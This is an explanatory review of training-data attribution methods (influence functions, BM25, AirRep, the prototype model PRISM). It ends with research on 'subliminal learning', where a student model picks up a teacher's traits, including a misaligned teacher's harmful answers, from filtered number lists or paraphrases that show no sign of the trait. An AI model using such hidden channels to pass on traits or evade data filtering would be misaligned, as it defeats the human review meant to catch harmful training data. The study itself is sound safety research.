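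- **EK-FAC** treats each layer separately and describes its part of H with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. It then corrects the estimated curvature along each of the resulting directions.
- **TRAK** compresses each gradient into 4,000 random mixtures of its entries and applies the influence formula to those. It then multiplies each document's score by 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average probability that the model gives the document's tokens.
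- **Representation similarity** compares the final layer's representation at the last token of the document with the one at the last token of the question. It uses no gradients.
- **BM25** is a standard formula from search engines that ignores the model altogether. It adds up points for each word that the question and the document share, with more points for rare words and a deduction for long documents.

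The table gives recall on the function task.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK with 126,976 mixtures | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On the sorting task, BM25 again found every document, while EK-FAC averaged 0.19 and representation similarity 0.14.

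The version of TRAK with more mixtures still finds half of the documents, so much of TRAK's collapse comes from its compression. The first two columns differ in both the number of documents per fact and the number of times the model trained on each document. Every training run without distractors had about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. The decline could come from repeating facts across documents, from training on each document fewer times, or from both.

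BM25 could find the right documents just by searching for the name f7, which appears only in those documents and the question. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task easy and call for data in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut.

They conclude from the low scores of representation similarity that final representations alone lack useful signals. That conclusion is broader than their test, which used one layer and one token. The representation at the end of a cheat sheet probably reflects what follows a cheat sheet more than the value of f7. With distractors, representation similarity did worse than chance and ranked nearly every distractor above the real documents for the same fact, presumably because a distractor looks almost exactly like the question.

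It is debatable whether the distractors are wrong answers. The distractor for g7 ends in v7, the right answer to the question about f7, and distractors are the only training texts that use the question's wording. Training on this one may well have made the model more likely to output v7 after "The output of". A method that ranks it highly fails to find the source of the fact, but it could still have correctly identified text that raised the probability of v7.

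### Evidence in a few tokens

Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to how the methods combine tokens. A document's score is an average over its tokens, about 240 here, most of which have nothing to do with the fact. The relevant tokens, such as v7, also get very small scores because the model has learned to predict them.

To see why, let p be the probability that the model gives to the right token. The usual loss has the gradient

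∇(−log p) = −∇p / p.

The log-odds of the token are log(p/(1 − p)), and their negative has the gradient

∇(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −∇p/p − ∇p/(1 − p) = −∇p / (p(1 − p)).

The usual gradient is therefore the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a token predicted with 99 percent probability and 0.5 for one predicted with 50 percent probability, such as an arbitrary number in an example. The better the model has learned the answer, the less the answer contributes to the document's score. Representer points give little weight to well-fitted images for the same reason.

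The researchers made two changes. They used log-odds gradients for the documents, and they averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. They tested the changes on Grad-Dot, which multiplies the two gradients and leaves out H, with 50 documents per fact and distractors. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both. In one example from the sorting task, the names of items scored highest under the usual loss, and a correct document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the names of the queues scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

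Across six gradient methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. EK-FAC reached 1.00 on both versions of the function task but only 0.55 on the sorting task. Standard TRAK hardly improved. Its recall with 50 documents stayed at 0.07 because its compression mixes all the tokens together and leaves no token scores to select from. A version that compresses each layer separately keeps token scores and reached 0.91.

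Part of the original failure with distractors has a simpler cause, which is that averaging the token scores favours short texts. A distractor is about 12 tokens long, so its answer token makes up about 1/12 of the average, whereas a single answer token in a real document makes up about 1/240. Summing the scores removes this advantage. With log-odds gradients and no selection of tokens, it raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.18 to 0.99. TRAK's factor of 1 − p̄ increased the distractors' advantage. It was about 20 times as large for a distractor as for a real document, because the model had memorised the real documents but predicted the distractors less well.

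Switching to log-odds departs from the theory behind influence functions, which requires the gradient of the loss that training minimised. The switch probably helps because influence functions underestimate the influence of text that the trained model fits well, as they did with classifiers.

### Removing the documents and training again

Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on real facts by removing training examples and retraining. They used mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of about 1.56 million short training examples annotated with the facts they state. They picked 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The collection has 11,522 examples that state these facts, so each method chose that many examples to remove. For each method, the researchers then fine-tuned the original model again without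 the chosen examples.

| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts | Share of the fact-stating examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 9 points | 100% |
| BM25's choice | 15 points | 76% |
| TRAK's choice | 8 points | 13% |
| TRAK's choice with log-odds only | 40 points | 24% |
| EK-FAC's choice | 30 points | 17% |
| EK-FAC's choice with log-odds | 44 points | 27% |

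Models retrained with nothing removed got 86 percent of the facts right, which shows how much a new random seed can change the results. Models retrained without any examples that stated the facts still got more than three quarters right. They may have learned some of the facts in their original training and needed fine-tuning only to learn how to answer. Similar facts could also have led them to the right answers.

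The examples that EK-FAC chose with log-odds gradients evidently mattered more, even though nearly three quarters of the examples that state the facts were still in the training data. Accuracy also fell by 15 points on other facts of the same kinds, which suggests that the method had partly found examples that teach the model how to answer a type of question. Accuracy on facts of other kinds barely changed.

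BM25 thus did best on CATT but much worse than the improved gradient methods here. In CATT, a model can learn a fact only from the documents that state it, but a model trained on real text can often arrive at an answer in other ways.

### Similar text with little effect

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied influence functions to much larger models. It saves storage by approximating each training example's gradient. After a random compression, the gradient for one large layer of OLMo-3-7B is a table of 256 by 688 numbers, about 176,000 in all. LoRIF replaces the table with two lists, of 256 and 688 numbers, whose products approximate its entries. It also keeps only the most important directions of the Hessian. The gradient approximation is crude, but the storage it saves allows less random compression, which matters more for accuracy.

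The LoRIF paper compared its method with representation similarity and with LoGRA, an earlier influence method that stores the full tables, on the 2.2 million examples used to fine-tune OLMo-3-7B. For each of 1,000 answers from the model, the researchers took the eight training examples each method ranked highest, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much more probable the answer became. A language model also rated how relevant the top example looked, from 1 to 5.

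| Method | Relevance of the top example | Gain in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.14% |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.55% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.99% |

The examples found by representation similarity looked more relevant than LoGRA's, but training on them had about a quarter of the effect. However, the test favours gradient methods, because they select examples whose gradients point the same way as the answer's, and an extra training step moves the model along those gradients.

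A second experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small separately on 100 random halves of its training data and checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each half predicted how well the resulting model did on a given text. The rank correlation was 0.01 for representation similarity, 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF and 0.39 for EK-FAC. Representation similarity therefore barely predicted the effect of the data, at least in this model.

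The researchers also found one training example that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many different questions about sensitive subjects, from verbal abuse to a negligence case. In it, a user asks for a hateful monologue set in an imaginary future, and the assistant voices concern, adds a disclaimer and writes it anyway. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reuses this pattern of complying with a disclaimer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the example and retraining the model. Representation similarity retrieved text on the subject of each question, so a search by topic could miss such a pattern.

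### When similarity does well

Zhe Li, Wei Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), favouring representation similarity over influence functions. Yu and colleagues took the version of representation similarity they tested from this paper.

The choice of task can produce such a reversal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, checked how often the top-ranked training example had the same label as the test example. On a data set with safe and unsafe responses, an ordinary text-embedding model (which turns text into a list of numbers for comparison) matched the safety label 91 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for LoGRA. When the label was which of 66 language tasks an example belonged to, the embedding model matched it 51 percent of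 the time and LoGRA 85 percent. Neither result establishes that the retrieved example affected the output, since similarity can find examples with the same label very well if the label is evident from the text.

Their own method, AirRep, trains the representations to predict influence:

1. From a pool of 100,000 examples, the researchers drew 100 random subsets of 1,000 and fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each.
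2. They recorded the loss of every resulting model on 10,000 other examples.
3. They trained an encoder with 30 million parameters to give a higher score, for each of those examples, to the subset that had led to a lower loss.

They repeated the first two steps with new pools until they had fine-tuned 10,000 models. The score for a subset is a weighted average over its examples, with the most weight on those most strongly connected to the test example.

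Sun and colleagues tested how well AirRep's scores predict the results of training on random subsets, the same kind of test that Li and colleagues used for LoRIF. Averaged over four data sets, the rank correlation was 0.26 for AirRep, 0.18 for LoGRA and 0.04 for the language model's own final representations. AirRep's encoder began as the embedding model from the labelling test, which scored 0.08. Training the encoder raised the score to 0.20, and the weighted average raised it to 0.26.

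Similarity can therefore predict influence fairly well by current standards, if someone trains the representations for it. But AirRep computes its own representations, without using the internals of the model whose output it explains. It gives the same ranking for any model, so it can't detect influence peculiar to one. The version trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as the best gradient methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters, which suggests that much of a text's influence is common to different models. AirRep's score benefits from training on the same kind of outcome as the test measures, though with different examples.

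Once trained, AirRep uses roughly a hundredth of the computation that gradient methods need. Sun and colleagues estimate that, after about 475,000 examples, a version just good enough to beat LoGRA at a similar storage size has saved as much computation as its training used.

### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the methods' document rankings with each other instead of scoring them on a task. They tested 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models on five data sets each and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 documents for every combination of model and data set.

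Agreement between families of methods was low, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This hardly varied with the base model. Given these results, Steerling's search for similar training text can't substitute for an estimate of influence, because it relies on an embedding model.

Even methods in the same family agreed only moderately. Rankings from methods that multiply gradients directly were almost uncorrelated with those from a method that uses the inverse Hessian, although all of these methods start from the same gradients.

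Schoenegger and Roth also tried a more lenient test, in which they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only word overlap and embeddings got above 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They suggest this partial agreement could explain why different families often do about equally well in practice. However, the test may overstate agreement because it fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranked every document in reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor.

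Their reading of individual cases suggests some reasons for the differences. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a template, such as the same instruction to adopt a persona. Gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. These texts differ in topic, but in both the assistant explains a limit instead of solving a task.

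The study measures agreement between methods, so it can't show which one is right. If two methods disagree, either at least one is wrong or they are estimating different quantities.

### Removing, reweighting or rewriting

Whether a document caused an answer depends on what one imagines doing to the document. One can remove it, change its weight or rewrite it. A toy model that only counts shows how different the results can be. Suppose that it has read n documents about f7 and gives each of 100 possible answers the probability

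(number of documents that state the answer + 0.01) / (n + 1).

With 50 documents that all state v7, the possible changes have these effects:

| Change | Probability of v7 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9806 |
| Count one document twice | 0.9810 |
| Remove one document | 0.9802 |
| Rewrite one document to state v9 | 0.9610 |
| Remove all 50 documents | 0.0100 |
| Rewrite all 50 documents to state v9 | 0.0002 |

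Rewriting one of the 50 documents to state v9 instead of v7 lowers the probability of v7 about 50 times as much as removing that document. The other 49 compensate for a removed document, but a rewritten one shifts probability from v7 to v9. Removing all 50 reduces the model's answer to a guess, while rewriting all 50 makes the model output v9 with 98 percent probability.

Influence functions estimate the effect of reweighting training examples. In the toy model, they would rate each of the 50 documents as unimportant, although the model answers correctly only because it was trained on them. Garima and colleagues raised the same problem about copies in the training data; here the documents are paraphrases. CATT's recall gives credit for finding the whole group, even if each document matters little on its own.

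Reweighting estimates still partly predict the effects of removing training texts. Li and colleagues took 1,024 training texts, removed 50 one at a time, and retrained GPT-2 small with 50 random seeds for each removal to average out the noise. LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. They also removed large groups of texts from the full training data and measured perplexity (higher means worse predictions) on ten test texts. Removing the quarter of the data that LoRIF ranked highest for a text raised its perplexity by 13.1. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter lowered it by 4.2, even though the model had less training data. The sign of the score was therefore informative for large groups, though the test covered only ten texts.

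Someone who wants to correct a model's behaviour might rewrite a training example instead of removing it. Li and colleagues propose replacing the response in the hateful-monologue example with a refusal, then testing the model again on the affected questions. An estimate of the effect of removing the example wouldn't predict the result, because the model would also learn from the new response.

A high rank therefore means something different for each method:

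| Method | What a high rank indicates |
|---|---|
| BM25 | The text shares rare words with the question |
| Representation similarity | The model's representation at the end of the text resembles the one at the end of the question |
| AirRep | Fine-tuning a small model on such text tended to help with such questions |
| EK-FAC, TRAK and LoRIF | A little more weight on the text would make the output more probable |
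| EK-FAC with log-odds | Raising the odds of the text's tokens would also raise the odds of the output, even if the model already predicts the text well |

None of these shows that the model would have answered differently without the text, which only retraining can settle. Someone who wants to find where in the training text a model could have gotten a fact should probably start with BM25. On CATT, it took a few seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC took up to 39 hours on a GPU to rank 5,000 documents. But deleting what BM25 finds won't reliably remove the fact from the model, since the models trained without any sentences stating the 50 facts still got most of them right.

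## PRISM, a language model that predicts through training-data prototypes

BM25, EK-FAC and the other methods in those tests look for relevant training text after a model has produced its output. A case-based model predicts by comparing the input with stored cases, much as a birdwatcher names a bird because its head looks like one in a field guide. The comparison is part of how the model reaches its prediction, but people may still misinterpret what it means. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in an image classifier called ProtoPNet.

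### ProtoPNet and what its prototypes match

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network) to tell 200 species of birds apart. Rudin was on the team, and the model is an attempt at interpretable vision, where she grants that very complex networks dominate. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each with its own representation.
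2. For each prototype, the model finds the patch with the closest representation and converts the distance into a similarity score. There are ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.
3. The model multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

For example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for similarity to that species' head and 4.4 for similarity to its wing.

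The prototypes begin as arbitrary lists of numbers. Training moves a patch of each image closer to a prototype of the image's own species and moves the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest real patch from a training photograph of the species, so a reader can see the patch it stands for. Chen and colleagues tested six base networks. Adding prototypes lowered accuracy in four, by up to 3.5 percentage points, and raised it in the other two, by up to 2.9.

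The explanation "this looks like that" is true of the representations but less reliable as a statement about pictures. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for people to notice and got ProtoPNet to find a prototype of a bird's head on another bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The model still named the species correctly. In a second experiment, they compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs. Similarity scores for those species then dropped sharply on uncompressed test photographs, although these looked the same to a person. The model had learned to use the compression, and no one could have seen this from the displayed pairs of patches. Training against the added noise helped but lowered accuracy.

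These were deliberate attempts to mislead the model. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) instead used ordinary photographs and checked whether a prototype found the same body part in at least 80 percent of the test images of its species. Depending on the base network, only 15 to 32 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes did. Even a prototype that finds the right place may be responding to something outside it, because each patch's representation can depend on pixels elsewhere in the image (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*).

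Later designs had more consistent prototypes without losing accuracy. With one base network, 21 percent of prototypes were consistent in ProtoPNet and 72 percent in the version Huang and colleagues proposed, while accuracy rose from 80.1 to 86.5 percent. The ordinary network scored 82.2 percent. Huang and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better prototypes.

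People find the explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants believed 73 percent of ProtoPNet's correct predictions after seeing the matched patches, but also 54 percent of the incorrect ones. Across all the explanation methods in the study, participants said they would choose an unexplained model only if it were 6 to 11 points more accurate. They were thus willing to give up more accuracy for explanations than ProtoPNet requires, although the explanations hardly helped them notice mistakes.

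### From pictures to text

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapts ProtoPNet's idea to language with PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling). PRISM puts its prototypes in the hidden-state space and reuses the output weights that any language model already has. A direct copy of ProtoPNet would give every prototype its own score for every token in the vocabulary, which would add over 800 million weights with 16,384 prototypes and about 50,000 tokens.

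Let z be the hidden state that reaches the output layer. PRISM calculates the cosine between z and every prototype pᵢ, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the k largest. These are the activations aᵢ. The active prototypes then rebuild the hidden state as well as they can, and a residual r holds the rest:

ẑ = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ and r = z − ẑ.

With W for the output weights, the logits are

Wz = Wr + Σᵢ aᵢ(Wpᵢ).

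Each Wpᵢ is a fixed list of scores, one for every token, and only its strength aᵢ varies with the text. In the largest PRISM model, one prototype is active after "The Riverwalk in San" and gives high scores to "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". Another is active after a large number and gives high scores to "dollars" and "euros".

This is the same kind of sum as in Steerling-8B, and its exactness again proves little. The difference is that Steerling's known concepts come with names, while PRISM's prototypes have to stay close to real text. (The similarly named *Prototype Transformer* (2026) uses "prototype" for learned communication channels inside the network, not for anything tied to training examples.)

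### Keeping prototypes near real text

PRISM's training objective has four parts. The first is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and the second penalises the size of the residual. Alone, these two would produce something like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, whose directions may lie far from any actual hidden state. The other two are clustering losses. For a batch of T tokens and K prototypes, they are

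L₁ = −(1/K) Σᵢ maxₜ aₜᵢ and L₂ = −(1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ aₜᵢ.

Suppose a batch has three tokens, and there are two prototypes with these activations (invented numbers):

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Prototype B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

L₁ averages each prototype's similarity to its closest token and negates the result, which gives −(0.9 + 0.4)/2 = −0.65. Lowering it pulls A and token 1 together, and B and token 3. L₂ does the same with each token's similarity to its closest prototype, which gives −(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = −0.70, so lowering it also pulls token 2 towards A. Together, the two terms pull on every prototype and every token, whereas L₁ alone would miss any token that was no prototype's closest match, and L₂ alone would miss any prototype that was no token's closest match.

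PRISM's prototypes are cluster centres, and it never replaces them with real examples as ProtoPNet does. Ley and colleagues argue that a token in context was followed by only one next token in the training text, whereas its representation stands for a range of possible continuations. In the larger models, the average cosine between a prototype and its nearest token in held-out text was 0.94 or higher. So nearly every prototype has real text close to it, but the texts around it may still have nothing in common that a person would recognise. Most of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the body-part test even though they were identical to the representations of training patches.

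Ley and colleagues tested the effect of clustering on a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Adding the clustering losses raised the average cosine from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. The prototypes also became more specific. In a sentence about a "yummy cake", the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" when the model was trained without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" when it was trained with it.

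### One sentence from a children's story

The paper's main example from this model is the unfinished sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". PRISM considers "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" all likely. Sixteen prototypes are active, and Ley and colleagues describe four:

| Prototype | Description | Tokens it supports here |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | Idioms and set phrases | bit |
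| 76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | Abstract ways to repair things | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

The logit for "help" comes mainly from prototypes 76 and 497, and the logit for "bit" mainly from 605, which fits the phrase "a little bit". The program also shows passages from the training stories where each prototype is strongly active. The passages for 884 involve care and love, effort, and creativity.

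The contributions to the logits in this display are exact, so reducing prototype 605 while leaving everything else alone would lower the score of "bit" by a known amount. The passages are found by searching for similar representations, and they help a person guess what the prototype stands for. The paper makes the stronger claim that these neighbourhoods "shaped" the prototypes. The clustering losses do let nearby tokens pull on a prototype, but a passage that is close at the end of training may not have been close earlier, when most of the shaping may have happened. A language model wrote the short descriptions from the top tokens and passages, so they have the usual problems of labels based on the strongest examples.

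The chart of this example merges the other twelve prototypes and the residual into one column, so it doesn't show how much of the prediction has no readable explanation. On average, removing all prototypes raised the loss by 8.1, which ruins the model, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by almost half. The predictions therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, but the residual still matters a good deal.

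Allowing more active prototypes makes PRISM rely less on the residual but makes each explanation harder to read. With 64 active prototypes instead of 16, removing the residual worsened performance by only 0.20. But the right token ranked about 43rd on average in the active prototypes' signatures, compared with 15th with 16 active prototypes and 5th with eight.

### The price in accuracy

Ley and colleagues measured how much performance PRISM loses by predicting through prototypes. They trained PRISM and ordinary GPT-style models on the same text, with the same underlying network. The table shows results after 10 billion tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and the benchmark average covers seven multiple-choice tests.

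| Size and training text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Benchmarks, ordinary | Benchmarks, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| 350M, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| 760M, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| 1.6B, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| 1.6B, Nemotron | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

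PRISM's perplexity is 5 to 15 percent worse in every pair. Its benchmark scores are lower in four pairs and equal in one.

The fourth row is weak evidence that PRISM's deficit disappears in large models. Ley and colleagues call that PRISM model "a later stronger run", and it had different settings from the smaller ones: twice as many prototypes, 32 active at a time instead of 256, and half the weight on clustering. The Nemotron pair, at the same size, has the widest benchmark gap in the table. One noisy test, BoolQ, also moves the averages a lot. At 760 million parameters, PRISM's 9-point deficit on this set of yes-or-no questions accounts for more than half of its overall deficit. I would trust the perplexities more than the benchmark averages.

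On Nemotron, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach a benchmark average of 49.75 and a perplexity of 15.26, just ahead of the ordinary model's results after 10 billion. At 40 billion it was still behind on both measures. The table has no ordinary model trained on 50 billion tokens, so the gap at that amount of data is unknown.

PRISM's other overheads are small. At the largest size, the prototypes add 1.7 percent to the number of parameters, and training runs at 97 percent of the normal speed. OpenAI's weight-sparse models add far more computation, but they expose steps throughout the network, which PRISM isn't designed to do.

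### Why attribution gets faster

To estimate which training tokens affected an output, Ley and colleagues use an influence function in which only the prototypes can move, so the gradients and the Hessian H cover the prototypes instead of all the weights. For the next-token loss, the part of the training gradient that belongs to prototype i is

aᵢ (Wᵀπ − w_y).

Here π is the list of probabilities the prototypes would give without the residual, and w_y holds the output weights for the actual next token. If a prototype is inactive, aᵢ and the gradient are both zero. The expression in brackets is the same for all active prototypes.

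This makes the gradient easy to store. With 1,024 prototypes of 768 numbers each, it has 786,432 entries, but if 16 prototypes are active, the program can save just their identities, their activations, the next token, a short summary of π and a few figures for the clustering losses. It makes these records once, so it doesn't have to run the training text through the network again when someone asks about a new output. It calculates the output's gradient, multiplies it by H⁻¹ and combines the result with the records.

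In a test on TinyStories, scoring with the stored records was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC, which the paper rounds to 500. Without the stored records, calculating scores for the prototypes was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all of the gain comes from storage rather than from having fewer parameters to consider. Someone using EK-FAC could also store gradients, but when Ley and colleagues compressed them to the same size as PRISM's records, the rankings lost more of their accuracy.

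The clustering losses make H⁻¹ easier to approximate. H links any two prototypes that are often active together, and clustering weakens those links relative to the curvature around each single prototype. The program can then drop the links and divide by one number per prototype. This shortcut recovered about 80 percent of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation placed in its top 5 percent. The mathematical argument for the shortcut covers the reconstruction and clustering losses but leaves out the curvature of the next-token loss, and it assumes that the set of active prototypes doesn't change.

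These results cover only speed and agreement with a slower version of the same score. The only outside check compared PRISM's rankings with EK-FAC's, on five query contexts and one small model. Ley and colleagues found substantial overlap, but they describe EK-FAC as a reference and not the truth. They did not remove training text and retrain the model to test the rankings. EK-FAC missed many of the relevant documents in Yu and colleagues' tests, so agreement with it is modest support. PRISM's score probably also shares EK-FAC's bias against text that the model has learned well, because the bracket above approaches zero as π approaches certainty about the right token.

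### The network below the prototypes

A prototype explains only the last step of a prediction. In the sentence about Timmy, the explanation shows that prototype 605 made "bit" more likely, but not how twelve layers of attention and MLP blocks detected that a set phrase had begun. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest putting prototypes inside the network too.

Training a TinyStories model from scratch with prototypes produced an average cosine of 0.99, while adding prototypes to a finished model produced at most 0.47. This is evidence that the lower layers learn to arrange their hidden states around the prototypes when everything trains together. It also means that PRISM can't simply be attached to an existing model with the same result.

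Changing prototypes changes what the model writes. Ley and colleagues used a keyword search to pick 86 prototypes associated with sexual content, out of 16,384 in total, and suppressed them while the model wrote. A language model rated 50,000 pairs of texts for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppression lowered the average rating from 0.67 to 0.15 and hardly changed the rating for writing quality. The program suppressed each prototype by subtracting five times its contribution, which left a push in the opposite direction four times as strong as the original. A model that had never seen the relevant training text would have no such push, so the paper is wrong to describe suppression as "effectively removing the impact of given data subsets". The experiment is good evidence that prototypes control outputs, but it provides little evidence about which documents taught the model to produce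 them.

Retraining without a document could also change the hidden states, and therefore which prototypes become active. Ley and colleagues give this as one reason for further retraining studies, but argue that questions about one finished model are worth answering too. Their scores apply to single tokens, and they leave open how to combine the scores properly into one for a whole document.

These limits matter for the developers' intended use. Ley began the work as an intern at Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, and another author, Julius Adebayo, signed the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) as its co-founder and chief executive. Guide Labs' December 2025 announcement, *PRISM*, opens with publishers' lawsuits and the question of what training data a model relies on when it produces an output. If a publisher sued over one article, PRISM could quickly show that the article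 and the output use the same prototypes. The court would probably also want to know whether the model could have written the same thing without the article, and someone would still have to retrain the model to find out.

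## When the text of the training data does not show its effect

PRISM and Steerling-8B respond to questions about training data with passages for a person to read. This helps only if the reader can tell from a passage what it might have taught the model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model could learn a preference for owls from lists of numbers, which a reader could not tell from the lists. They named this effect subliminal learning.

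### Owls in lists of numbers

The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls. Then they asked it for its favourite animal.

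Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time. Control students, whose numbers came from a teacher without a favourite, did so 12 percent of the time, so training on any numbers does not explain the difference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A student of a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, gave harmful answers too. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from that student's training data.

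In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud answers that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify the ones connected with a trait better than chance. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts a further control, in which shuffling the numbers across the teacher's answers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The shuffled data still contained every number, so a few telltale numbers can't have been the main cause in that model.

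*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a stricter test with ordinary sentences. A teacher model that loved dolphins reworded sentences on unrelated subjects, and a second model rejected any version that changed the meaning. Students trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher that had reworded the same sentences. When the teacher reworded sentences hostile to dolphins, such as one calling them "vicious bullies", its students still chose dolphins 18 points more often than the controls did. A second judge and a manual check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the hostility in only 0.3 percent of the accepted paraphrases.

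The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls. But for dolphins, anyone judging the data by its meaning would have predicted no effect or the opposite effect.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. A made-up model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, illustrates the theorem. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is b.

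1. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 1. As a side effect, its output on number prompts also rises to 1.
2. The student starts from zero and learns only to output 1 on number prompts. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5.
3. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although its training never involved owls.

Suppose we train another model on the same data, but its output on number prompts is a − b. Training then gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so the model ends up with a negative preference for owls.

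For a real network, let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of how fast each output on the student's training prompts changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. A student that minimises the squared difference takes its first gradient step in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The product of this direction with the teacher's change is

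Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs the student copies. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, the student's step also reduces the teacher's loss on that trait, even though the student is training on something else.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that this guarantees only the first step. The shared outputs may also reflect very little of the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen taught image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to copy only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Students made the swap about 41 percent as often as their teachers in a narrow network, but hardly ever in two small convolutional networks.

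In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether later steps continue to help. They used a digit classifier with three extra outputs that stood for no digit. Students learned to copy only those three outputs, and only on images of random noise. The students then recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

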